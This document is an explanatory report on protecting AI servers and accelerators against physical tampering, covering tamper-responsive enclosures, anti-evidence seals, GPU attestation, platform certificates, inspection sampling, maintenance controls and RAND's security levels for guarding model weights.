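5. If someone has cut or replaced the enclosure, the measurements come out differently, the device computes a wrong key, and the secret stays encrypted.

Two measurements of the same mesh never agree exactly, so the device has to correct small errors without also correcting the changes caused by a drill hole. O'Gara and colleagues note that once the device has started, the same circuit can switch to watching for intrusions and delete the decrypted secrets if it detects one. They also distinguish these enclosures from the PUFs built into the memory of many ordinary chips, which produce a key but do not protect the rest of the chip against tampering.

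Petrie and Aarne point out several weaknesses in this approach. Computing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine. During the computation, the key passes through wires and registers that a skilled attacker might probe, unless the attacker must destroy the enclosure to reach them. It is also a poor way to disable a stolen accelerator. If the encrypted item is firmware that every unit shares, one leaked copy unlocks all of them, and a single employee could leak it.

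That last weakness matters less for shipping, where the secret worth protecting is the signing key. Each device has a different key, so an attacker who obtains one learns nothing about the others. A PUF enclosure also protects a device that is switched off, as servers in transit normally are.

### Erasing secrets and staying awake

Erasing a large amount of data takes time, so the usual approach is to keep the data encrypted and erase only the key, which may be just 32 bytes long. The Time Trap's designers estimate that erasing its key takes a few millionths of a second. Some commercial security modules already delete their keys when they detect tampering.

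Researchers have also considered disabling the accelerator itself. Petrie and Aarne list a capacitor that discharges a destructive voltage into the chip, one-time fuses spread through it that spoil its configuration, and a layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot when ignited. They want these to stop an accelerator's owner from breaking a commitment about how it will be used. A buyer worried about tampering in transit only needs an opened server to lose its ability to prove its identity. The buyer can then reject it, and the manufacturer can inspect it and give it a new key.

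Sensors that monitor a mesh need electricity, which a crate in an airport warehouse doesn't have. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose continuous power during shipment, and compare it with the refrigeration carriers already provide for frozen goods. They also suggest a battery inside the enclosure that would last through shipping and storage.

A battery looks simpler than plugging crates in at every stop. A sensing circuit that draws one milliwatt would use about 1.4 watt-hours in sixty days, less than an ordinary AA battery holds. Plugging in would require the cooperation of every carrier and warehouse on the route, and the sensors would lose power if one of them failed to do it.

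The designer has to decide whether the secrets are erased when the power runs out. If they survive, an attacker can wait for the battery to die or drain it. If they are erased, a shipment that spends an extra month in customs arrives looking as though someone broke into it. Johnston and colleagues say that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish a failed battery from tampering. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a replaceable battery outside the protected area and smaller ones inside it, which would trigger the response if the outer battery stayed disconnected for longer than maintenance takes. The delay gives a technician time to replace the battery, but an intruder who learns its length knows how long they have before the response triggers.

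### Why accelerators are hard to enclose

Tamper-responsive enclosures have protected cryptographic modules for decades, but most hardware security research concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. A B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. One that also surrounds the cooler has to let air or liquid through its walls, and an attacker might be able to insert a probe through an air opening. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam with no straight path through it, and a radio sensor could monitor the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

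Data also has to pass in and out of the enclosure, and an interposer outside can intercept any that leaves unencrypted. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all this traffic on the H100's ordinary computing circuits would take roughly 3% of its capacity. Blackwell's built-in link encryption has since reduced this overhead.

Repair is harder to accommodate, because nobody should be able to open the enclosure after the factory closes it. Suppose each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year. The chance of at least one failure rises to 34% in an enclosure around eight accelerators and about 97% in one around a rack of 72. A manufacturer could include spare accelerators, as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory. Petrie and Aarne think this could suit NVIDIA's rack, where every GPU connects through central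 switches, better than Google's clusters, whose chips are linked in a grid that a single failure disrupts. Small enclosures avoid the problem but must closely fit each model of chip, so they take longer to design.

False alarms could be more expensive than failures. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand per year would destroy a hundred accelerators a year if each alarm destroyed the chip. Even a harmless alarm could interrupt a training run. Shipping would make false alarms more likely, because crates can be dropped or get cold in cargo holds, and sudden changes in temperature may set off tamper sensors. A destructive response also helps a saboteur, who could ruin the hardware just by shaking or chilling its crate.

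Estimates of what buyers would pay are largely guesswork. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an extra 1–2% on total cost might be acceptable in typical conditions, 5% if regulators demanded it, and 20% with strong support from governments and company leaders. On a $400,000 server, 1–2% is $4,000 to $8,000. O'Gara and colleagues expect the hardware to add only a modest percentage because accelerators already cost so much. The engineering time could be a larger burden than the hardware, since it would occupy the people who design the next generation of chips.

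### What exists and what researchers propose

Most proposals for enclosing accelerators come from researchers on hardware-enabled governance, who want chips to help prove or enforce commitments about AI development. The hardest attacker for them to defend against is the chip's owner, who may have years alone with it. Petrie and Aarne propose putting a small processor that checks the accelerator's work inside a protective enclosure. They consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking afterwards what the chips did, since breaking into many of them unnoticed would be difficult. They consider a tamper-responsive one necessary only if the chips must be prevented from breaking the rules in future. They expect tamper-evident enclosures to be quicker to build, and suggest borrowing the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear material.

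O'Gara and colleagues, in a report that grew out of a 2024 workshop, propose several protections that monitor and trigger one another, so that an attacker cannot study and defeat them one at a time. They also propose pairing components, so that a board will not work with a part it does not recognise. Pairing would help against a network card or memory module swapped before the case was sealed, which a seal on the outside cannot detect.

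Data centres already have cameras, and adhesive seals are cheap. According to Petrie and Aarne, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices in April 2025 with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Neither company publishes much about how the protection works, so outsiders cannot tell how long it would withstand an attack. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but outsiders cannot estimate the cost per device.

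Tamper protection is less established for accelerators than for these small modules. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had extensively tested existing protections on the high-performance chips used for AI training. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protections would displace the others at the frontier of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work on the protections.

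Protection in transit could arrive much sooner than a permanent enclosure, because a crated server is switched off. It gives off no heat, exchanges no data and needs no repairs, so most of the obstacles to a permanent enclosure disappear. A manufacturer could line a reusable shipping crate with a sensing mesh, put an anti-evidence seal inside, and take both back after delivery. A false alarm would require an inspection and perhaps a return trip. The crate would have to withstand being loaded with a 1.5-tonne rack, and it would not prevent tampering by a data-centre technician or at a repair depot. But it would protect the part of the journey where buyers currently rely on tape.

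### A perfect copy of the seal

Suppose someone cuts the seal on a crate in a warehouse, alters a server inside and fits a perfect copy of the seal. Two countries later, the crate arrives at a data centre undamaged, and the number on its seal matches the shipping papers.

By assumption, no examination of the seal can reveal a perfect copy. Let p be the chance, before inspection, that someone has opened the crate, and q the chance that an opened crate passes inspection. If unopened crates always pass, the chance that a crate which passed had been opened is pq / (pq + 1 − p). If p is 1% and the inspection misses half of all intrusions (q = 0.5), a pass lowers the chance that the crate was opened to about 0.5%. If intruders always replace the seal with a perfect copy, q is 1 and the chance stays at 1%. The buyer has learned nothing from the inspection, but the custody record shows a clean handover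 at every stop. If someone finds an implant a year later, investigators who rely on that record will suspect the factory or the data centre's own staff.

Johnston observes that a counterfeit usually has to match only the surface of a seal and its apparent behaviour, and that forgers can use parts from new or used seals. They can also bribe someone at the seal's manufacturer to make a duplicate. The copy only has to pass the inspection, so a glitter pattern protects no better than a serial number if nobody compares it with its photograph.

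With an anti-evidence seal, the recipient checks a secret rather than an object. A forger could build an identical Time Trap and still not know the key that the original erased when light came in. Similarly, a visually identical replacement for a PUF enclosure would have the wrong electrical properties. An attacker would do better to target the sender's records, because someone who can read the file of secret keys or change the reference photograph doesn't need to defeat the seal.

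The buyer can also examine the server itself. An attestation check on delivery can detect altered firmware in the parts it covers, even if an attacker has copied the seal. If there is time to open only a few machines, the buyer should pick some of them at random. Opening only crates with damaged seals would catch careless thieves and accidental handling damage, but would miss tampering by anyone who could copy the seal.

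## Checking machines on arrival and after repair

A buyer who cannot rely on a seal has to check the machine itself. Attestation can show that a genuine GPU started with approved firmware, and an X-ray can show that nobody soldered an extra chip onto the board beside it, but neither check can replace the other. Acceptance testing (the checks a buyer makes before putting a machine into service) therefore depends on knowing which alterations each check would catch.

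### How a GPU proves its identity

NVIDIA publishes only overviews of how its GPUs perform attestation, so Gu and colleagues worked out the details for the H100 by intercepting exchanges between the GPU and NVIDIA's software. Attestation starts in the factory.

1. NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to this device.
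2. Each time the GPU starts, permanent code inside it loads the first piece of replaceable firmware and checks its signature. The GPU then mixes its fused secret with measurements (hashes) of the firmware to compute a second key pair, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
3. The buyer's checking program, called the verifier, collects the chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It substitutes its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the others.
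4. The verifier picks a fresh random number and asks for a report. The GPU returns 64 records, each with the hash of something it measured, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and signs them with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and firmware versions that the GPU reported, and compares them with the records. A single mismatch fails the GPU.

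A developer's outline of the process in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, on NVIDIA's forum, starts with a random number. As in a debug unlock, the number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer.

Passing the check shows that a chip with an NVIDIA-certified key reported firmware that NVIDIA approves. To confirm that it is the chip they ordered, buyers also need a list of the GPUs' identities, which the seller should send separately from the goods. NVIDIA usually bundles part of the firmware with the driver, so a buyer who installs a fresh driver also installs that part, and nobody handling the machine in transit could have altered it.

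### SPDM and NVIDIA's verification services

The driver and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard maintained by the industry association DMTF. DMTF published version 1.4 as the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). SPDM became an international standard in February 2026, as part of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). A verifier can use SPDM messages to fetch a device's certificates, challenge the device to prove that it holds the matching private key, and collect signed measurements.

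Any component with its own processor and key can support attestation, including network cards, which may be more useful to a spy than GPUs if altered. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists support in three generations of its ConnectX network cards, in the BlueField-3 and in its newest NVLink switch chip. These devices use SPDM 1.1, an older version that already includes certificates, challenges and measurements. A buyer can therefore check the network cards in a new server as well as its GPUs, if somebody sets up a verifier.

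According to its *Architecture Overview*, NVIDIA runs three online services for this purpose. One stores signed reference values, another compares a GPU's report with them and returns a signed result, and a revocation service shows whether the certificate behind a set of reference values is still valid. Anyone can view the list of reference values. A query shown on a wiki page of the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, returned entries for GPU drivers, GPU start-up firmware, network cards and switches. An operator can write its own verifier with these values, but it still depends on NVIDIA to certify the devices and supply the right values.

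Some operators have reasons to run these checks themselves. NVIDIA states in its terms for the research version of the service that it collects the customer's IP address and information about the GPU's identity, which could reveal something about a fleet's size and location. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a local version for sites without an internet connection, called Trust Outpost, which stores copies of the reference and revocation data. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

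Intel describes its own attestation service and NVIDIA's as two independent verifiers. Intel's service checks the protected virtual machine and NVIDIA's checks the GPU, so neither would catch the other's mistakes.

A check can also fail without tampering. NVIDIA has warned that a repair feature on some Hopper GPUs can make attestation fail with certain driver versions. The feature burns fuses to permanently switch off a faulty memory channel, which changes what the GPU measures about itself. NVIDIA rightly says that these failures are not a security flaw, but a technician who has seen several harmless failures may dismiss one caused by tampering. Comparing each failure with the repair log helps, because the repair feature does not explain a failure on a GPU with no recorded memory repair.

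### What a clean report leaves out

A clean attestation report is good evidence that the GPU is authentic, but much weaker evidence that the system around it is unmodified or works as intended. NVIDIA nonetheless promotes attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended".

Only parts that can compute a signature take part in attestation. A connector, a voltage regulator or an ordinary memory module cannot sign, and neither can a passive device that monitors a bus. The parts on that bus still attest normally, as the processors did in the 2025 interposer experiments.

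Flawed firmware also passes if it is the maker's own. AMI's login flaw, for example, was in genuine firmware, which would match its reference value. The buyer therefore needs a separate rule about the oldest version it will accept. Start-up measurements also fail to detect an intruder who later exploits a flaw and changes only what is in memory.

Ruiloba Portilla (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* why a stolen key is a worse problem for attestation than for secure boot. A device needs only the maker's public key to check firmware, and it must protect that key from replacement but doesn't have to keep it secret. To attest, the chip must hold its own private key, and anyone who gets that key can forge reports. No theft of an NVIDIA GPU's key seems to have become public, though researchers have extracted Intel's equivalent with cheap equipment. The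 maker can revoke a stolen key only after somebody discovers the theft.

### Comparing the parts with the factory's list

A device's attestation covers only that device, while a platform certificate covers the whole machine. The certificate is a list of parts, with details such as model and serial numbers, that the manufacturer signs and ties to a security chip inside the machine. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) tested such lists on laptops and servers from Dell, HP, HPE and Intel's partners in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*. This guide, NIST's SP 1800-34, came out of a joint project with those companies.

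The test team started each new server over the network from the team's own system image, so that the checks did not rely on software that came with the machine. Diamond and colleagues recommend keeping the machine on a quarantined network until it passes. On the Dell server, a tool checked the signature on the list and then challenged the BMC to prove that it held a private key created in the factory. The tool scanned the hardware only after these steps, and reported any part that was missing or different. It works without a network connection, so isolated sites can use it.

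The evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. Many parts only report a model and serial number, which a counterfeiter can copy. The Seagate drives in the project had to sign a fresh challenge, so a copied serial number would not have been enough. They also sent signed hashes of their firmware, which the team compared with values it had received beforehand. A buyer without those values would learn which firmware a drive runs but not whether it is the right one.

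Diamond and colleagues simulated swapped components by giving Intel's tool the records of a different machine and by changing the virtual hardware of a virtual machine. The tools caught both. These tests were easy because no one tried to fool the scan, and Diamond and colleagues acknowledge in the guide that the project was not an exercise in attacking the system. Part of the checking relied on prototype NSA software not meant for production. None of the machines was an AI server. The project excluded any protection that a customer can't verify electronically, and the scan would miss a listening device that reports nothing.

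A manufacturer can also lock a server so that it will not start until the buyer enters a secret that only the two of them know. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as one of the more advanced supply chain protections. A warehouse worker could still open the case, but could not start the machine to change its settings.

### Images, weight and a known-good unit

Physical inspection can find a listening device that other checks miss. The most useful reference is a set of pictures of the same unit, taken before it left the factory and sent to the buyer by a separate route. The buyer photographs the boards again on arrival and investigates any difference. X-rays can also show parts hidden under a chip or inside a connector, although thick copper heat sinks obscure the image and may have to be removed first.

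Pictures of another unit of the same model are a weaker reference, because manufacturers change their suppliers of small components during production and two genuine boards can look different. If the buyer has only such pictures, the comparison unit should come from a different shipment, since a machine from the same crate may have the same alteration. The buyer can learn more by taking the comparison unit apart completely, but an eight-GPU server can cost about $400,000. A frontier developer can afford to dismantle one server per large order, but a small cloud company probably can't.

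Weighing a server is quick but crude. An eight-GPU server weighs 168 kg, so a scale accurate to 0.05% could be off by 84 grams and would miss an interposer of a few grams. It would detect a dummy server, a missing GPU or perhaps a tracker the size of a smartphone. Weighing modules individually is better because an extra chip makes up more of a network card's weight than of a server's. A forger who starts with a genuine card could still match its weight closely.

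The table sets these checks against some of the alterations that an attacker could make.

| Alteration | Attestation | Platform certificate | Images of the same unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed firmware in a part that attests | Detects it | Usually misses it | Miss it |
| Network card swapped for another of the same model | Detects it if the buyer has a list of identities | Detects it unless the new card copies the old serial number | May show different labels or scratches |
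| Interposer between a memory module and its slot | Misses it | Misses it | Show it if the slot is visible |
| New user account on the BMC | Usually misses it | Misses it | Miss it |
| Signing key copied, with no device left behind | Misses it | Misses it | May show that someone opened the case |

No single check in the table catches every kind of tampering. The simplest way to deal with an account planted on the baseboard management controller (BMC) is to erase the controller's settings and reinstall its firmware on arrival, whether or not a check finds anything.

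### Apple's checks on its own servers

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives an unusually full account of how the company checks AI servers before accepting them. The service it describes, introduced in 2024, runs AI models for users of iPhones and other Apple devices on servers built around Apple's own chips. The design assumes that sophisticated attackers may try to alter servers in the supply chain.

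Apple inventories each server's components at the factory and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams validate it again and cross-check data from independent sources, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys rooted in the server's own security processor. A user's device will not send data to a server that lacks a valid certificate.

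This last step enforces the inspection. A server that someone forgot to inspect would receive no requests on Apple's service, whereas in an ordinary data centre it would work just as well as the others.

Apple also plans for altered servers that its checks miss. Each device encrypts its request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it, and the system that chooses the group does not know who the user is. An attacker with one altered server would see a small share of requests and could not choose whose. The attacker would have to alter many servers to spy on a particular person, and altering many makes discovery more likely.

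Apple's account does not give the number of servers that have failed validation or explain how closely it compares the images. Apple designs the chips, servers and operating system, so it can decide what happens at the factory. A company that buys NVIDIA servers would have to negotiate the same imaging with the server's manufacturer, and only a large customer has much leverage.

Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, to which entries can be added but not removed. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. This improves on trusting a single company, because someone who stole one vendor's signing key could not forge the whole report. The announcement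 does not mention factory images or tamper switches for these machines. Apple planned to phase in the protections over a summer preview.

Other operators of large AI clusters appear to publish far less about what they check on delivery. They may check just as thoroughly but keep the details private so that attackers can't plan around them. However, their customers can't tell whether they do, and neither can a government that wants to know how well a developer protects its weights.

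### Using custody records

A chain-of-custody record can help a buyer decide which crates to inspect more closely, though it cannot prove that nobody opened a crate. For each handover, it should list both parties' names, the time and place, the seal's number and a photograph. It should identify each machine by its device certificate as well as its label, because the brokers in the dummy-server case allegedly moved the labels with a hair dryer.

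Buyers get more from the record if they compare it with documents that others produced, such as the factory's shipping list, the carrier's tracking data and the customs entry, because a forger would have to alter all of them. An unexplained stop or a two-day gap is a reason to inspect the whole shipment, even if every seal is intact.

Append-only ledgers like Apple's prevent a different kind of fraud, in which an insider quietly rewrites the history after an implant turns up. In a typical design, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. These ledgers don't prevent someone from making a false entry at the time of the handover.

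Records also usually end too early. Gigabyte could trace its rack from Taiwan to a Malaysian customer but not on to Shanghai. Ruiloba Portilla lists a proposal for verifying international agreements on AI by following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. The proposal is meant to reveal hidden clusters, but the logistics for millions of chips would be difficult. An operator can do the same for its own fleet much more easily, because its machines are in known buildings.

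### How many servers to open

Attestation and inventory scans run automatically, so an operator can use them on every machine. Taking servers apart is slow, so most operators would do it only for a sample.

Suppose that 5 of 1,000 delivered servers are altered, and the operator picks 100 at random for an inspection that never misses an alteration. The operator finds nothing only if all five are among the 900 unopened servers. The chance of this is 900/1,000 for one altered server. If that one stays unopened, 899 of the remaining 999 places are unopened, so the chance for the next is 899/999, and so on:

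(900/1,000) × (899/999) × (898/998) × (897/997) × (896/996) ≈ 0.59

The inspection therefore finds at least one altered server about 41% of the time.

The five fractions are nearly equal, so the formula can be simplified. If the operator opens a fraction f of the servers and k are altered, the chance of missing them all is roughly (1 − f)^k. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of five, (1 − f)^5 must be 0.05. The fifth root of 0.05 is about 0.55, so f is about 0.45, and the operator has to open about 450 servers.

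Inspectors sometimes miss alterations, so let d be the chance that an inspector notices the alteration when checking an altered server. Each altered server then escapes detection with probability 1 − fd, and the chance of missing all k of them is (1 − fd)^k.

| Servers opened, of 1,000 with 5 altered | Inspector notices every alteration | Notices half | Notices one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 23% | 10% |
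| 450 | 95% | 72% | 38% |
| 900 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 97% | 67% |

If inspectors notice half the alterations, the operator has to open about 900 servers instead of 450 to reach 95%. If they notice fewer than about 45%, opening all 1,000 is not enough.

The formula also assumes that misses happen by chance. An inspector with a camera will never see altered firmware, however many cases they open, so d is zero for that alteration. An operator with money for more checks may gain more by adding a second method than by checking more machines.

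Sampling is better at exposing widespread tampering than tampering with a few chosen targets. If inspectors open 100 of 1,000 servers and never miss an alteration, they have a 10% chance of finding a single altered server and about a 95% chance of finding at least one of 29. A clean sample is therefore fairly strong evidence against an alteration made on a production line, but weak evidence against tampering by a careful state agency that targets a few machines.

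Operators can better protect their most valuable models by waiting until after delivery to choose which servers will run them. Suppose a closely held model needs ten servers, and the operator draws them at random from the 1,000 after delivery. The chance that at least one is altered is about 5%. If inspectors then open all ten and notice half of any alterations, the chance that an altered server runs the model falls to about 2.5%, with a tenth of the work of opening 100. The operator must keep the draw secret until the servers are inside the building, or an insider could tell the attacker which crates to leave alone.

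### Spares and returned boards

These odds apply to a single delivery, but repairs continue for years. If 5% of the accelerators in a cluster of 100,000 fail each year, the operator replaces about 14 a day. If one replacement in 100,000 is altered, the chance of installing at least one altered part is about 5% in a year and 18% over four years.

An attacker gets one chance to alter a rack on its way to the customer, but an attacker with a contact at the spare parts depot can try repeatedly. Spares are also small enough to alter on a workbench, and the depot may know which site ordered each one.

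Pressure to restore service makes this worse. In an invented example in SP 1800-34, managers press the IT department to replace servers quickly, and the department does the work at night and on weekends with help from the reseller's technicians. The company notices slow performance and strange network traffic, and discovers that the servers contain counterfeit parts and malware. The simplest remedy is to keep spares on site and test them when they arrive, so that a technician can quickly replace a failed server with one that has already been checked.

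Each replacement also makes the machine differ from its factory list, so someone has to update the list. Diamond and colleagues tried three ways to do this. The owner can issue a supplementary certificate that records the change and refers to the original. With Intel's system, an administrator uploads the new configuration and Intel issues new records. For Dell servers, the manufacturer's technicians create a new list and Dell signs it.

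All three methods have the same weakness. If the technician scans whatever is in the machine and gets the result signed, an altered part will be listed as official, and every later scan will pass it. To reduce this risk, the operator can test the new part before anyone installs it, and someone other than the repairer should approve the updated list. The approver should also refuse changes that the repair did not call for, such as a new network card after a memory fault.

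Boards returned by the vendor need the same treatment as new ones, but the operator should first check whether each is its own board or a substitute. A chip's certificate does not show every past debug session, so the operator should also reinstall all the firmware it can.

Some repairs no longer require a technician's visit. NVIDIA's *RAS Repair* describes how certain Blackwell GPUs replace a failing memory channel with a spare one already on the chip package. This happens after repeated errors in the same part of the memory, if a spare is available. Each such repair saves a delivery and a visit, which lowers the operator's costs and gives an attacker fewer opportunities to tamper with the hardware. The feature does not help when a cable, a power supply or a network card fails.

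### Tools, remote sessions and visiting engineers

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must draw on and other organisations may adopt. It includes a family of controls for maintenance. Diamond and colleagues link their inventory checks to eleven controls in the catalogue, but none from this family, so an operator with platform certificates must still handle maintenance separately. Three of the maintenance controls matter most here.

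MA-3 requires the organisation to approve maintenance tools, control and monitor their use, and review old approvals from time to time. Stricter versions add requirements to inspect visitors' tools for improper changes, scan diagnostic media for malicious code, and stop equipment that holds the organisation's data from leaving the site.

An AI operator cannot avoid vendor tools entirely. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* uses the company's field diagnostic software to determine whether a GPU qualifies for return, so an operator who wants a replacement has to run it. On some Hopper GPUs, the memory repair that burns fuses also happens during these diagnostics. The operator should get the software directly from NVIDIA, check its signature, and run it on a server that holds no model weights and is disconnected from the rest of the cluster. Error logs and memory dumps can contain customer data, so a visiting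 engineer should not take them away on a laptop.

MA-4 requires the organisation to approve and monitor each remote maintenance session, use strong authentication, keep records, and close the session and its network connection when the work is done. One of the stricter versions requires the engineer's computer to be about as secure as the system under repair. Otherwise, the organisation has to disconnect the component and remove its data before the maintenance, then inspect and clean it afterwards before reconnecting it.

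A BMC login gives a vendor's engineer extensive control over an AI server. If the operator gives the vendor a permanent account for convenience, anyone who breaks into the vendor's support department gets the same access to every customer with such an account. A temporary account that works on one server and expires the same day limits the damage. Having the operator's own technician type the commands while the vendor's engineer watches a shared screen and gives advice is safer still. This is slower, and for an unusual fault the technician may not understand what they are typing.

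MA-5 requires the organisation to keep a list of authorised maintenance companies and staff, and to check that anyone who works without an escort has the right clearance. Others need a supervisor with both the clearance and the technical competence to follow the work. A security guard can make sure that a visitor stays at the right rack, but probably can't tell an ordinary replacement memory module from one with an interposer under it.

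These controls reduce the chance of an unauthorised change, but an authorised engineer can still bring an altered part without knowing it, so the operator has to check the machine as well as the visitor. Staff can save the BMC's account list, the firmware versions and the parts inventory before the work starts, and compare them afterwards. They should then restart the server and attest it before it receives any weights, because attestation of the earlier start-up does not cover firmware the engineer has just installed.

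## How much protection different attackers call for

Operators can't inspect every part of every server, so they have to decide which attackers they want to stop. A locked cage may be enough against a thief who wants GPUs to resell, but it would hardly slow an intelligence agency that has recruited the technician with the key. How much protection AI hardware needs depends on the attacker, and people who disagree about it often have different attackers in mind.

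### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five categories, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It pairs each category with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. Defences against a method generally start at the security level paired with the weakest category that scored above 1. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study on protecting the know-how behind AI models, reprints the definitions.

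| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper limit for one operation | Measures for hardware, suppliers and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some skill, several days, $1,000 | Devices with a root of trust; a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers seeking easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Guards, a log of visitors, a review of suppliers' security |
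| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Careful hardware sourcing; suppliers about as secure as the buyer; routine sweeps for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Audited hardware; confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion | Hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier; supervised access for everyone; rigorous device inspections |

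Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The SL3 row covers both criminal groups and insiders, although insiders have far less money and much better access. A repair technician who takes a gang's bribe would probably belong there too. For states, the budgets understate the danger, because an agency that already has tools and contacts pays much less for one more operation than an outsider starting from nothing.

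Hardware gets little attention at RAND's two lowest security levels. At SL3, RAND wants the operator to monitor and secure the full supply chain, including the air conditioners. At SL4, the operator stops trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware wherever a failure would expose the weights. At SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault, which would rule out a vendor's diagnostic laptop. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that it would probably require help from the national security community.

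An attacker's budget is a poor guide to whether they could tamper with hardware. The equipment for the 2025 attacks on encrypted server memory cost less than $1,000, which is within the budget of RAND's weakest attacker, but an amateur would still need skill and physical access to use it on a frontier developer's servers. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated hardware supply-chain attacks as much harder for the two weakest categories of attacker because these attacks take physical access, contacts in manufacturing or a long-term presence. They thought attackers in every category could exploit leaked passwords, wrong settings and flaws in the software supply chain. The experts were rating threats to research secrets, but the methods are largely the same for model weights.

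Criminals have carried out simpler physical attacks. RAND cites thieves who broke into a Chicago data centre, incapacitated the guard and took server equipment, in the fourth break-in there within two years. In London, attackers posing as night cleaners put devices that record keystrokes on a Japanese bank's computers to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Operators can therefore face physical attacks even when no state is targeting them. Criminals probably can't, however, alter a server so that it passes attestation and still gives them the weights.

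### A standard for the most capable states

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into requirements that a developer could follow. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adds guidance to controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. The group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It expects the standard's main user to be a company close to automating its own AI research.

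Models that need this protection would run in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave stays within one building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. The limit works only if the model is much larger than the output staff legitimately need to take out.

The control on tampering, SR-9, applies wherever confidential data exists unencrypted, so Thiergart and colleagues extend protection to the computing cores as well as the root of trust. They suggest that an accelerator could erase sensitive data when it detects interference, as the tamper-responsive enclosures described earlier would. However, they leave the choice of mechanism to each organisation's risk assessment and do not specify how long it should withstand an attack, so two developers could both claim to comply with SR-9 but have very different protection.

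The draft also requires accelerators to prove their identity and firmware to a remote party without relying on the host, and to keep the host out of protected memory even if an intruder controls the host. Thiergart and colleagues say current products fall short because NVIDIA's Blackwell depends on the host processor's confidential computing for memory isolation and code checks. The TEE.fail researchers exploited a similar dependence in earlier hardware by forging the processor's report. With Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, customers don't have to trust the host processor, so the requirement appears technically achievable.

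The draft calls for continuously assessing suppliers against one set of criteria, and for contracts that pass the same duties down to subcontractors. Before accepting a delivery, the buyer tests a sample of accelerators to confirm that they block the host from accessing their memory, produce valid attestation reports and reject unsigned firmware. The buyer also inspects critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Much of this refers to existing NIST guidance on supply chains, so it is less specific to AI hardware than the accelerator requirements are.

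Someone with the highest internal clearance must continuously escort vendors' engineers, and staff log everything the engineers do. Two authorised people must be present in the protected area at all times. These rules are stricter than the maintenance controls in the previous section.

Many of these measures could start within months, but accelerator features cannot. A chip's circuits are fixed at tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so memory isolation and on-chip tamper sensors cannot be added later. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell developers to give chipmakers their requirements during the architecture and design phases. Petrie and Aarne, cited earlier, estimate that chips with built-in tamper protection would displace others at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. If work started in December 2026, that would be roughly mid-2030 to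 late 2034, after the Task Force's target. A developer that needed only enough chips for one enclave might get them sooner, but the draft lists whether they would be available in time as an open question.

### What the US government asks for

In SP 800-239, NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centres, Guo and Tomlinson describe the AI hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured, and they list threats to management controllers. But they limit the draft to the computing environment and leave the site, the building, the supply chain and personnel to related work. They propose measures such as roots of trust and confidential computing, which help against altered firmware. They do not propose delivery inspections, seals or custody records, so an operator that followed the whole draft could still accept a server with an interposer inside.

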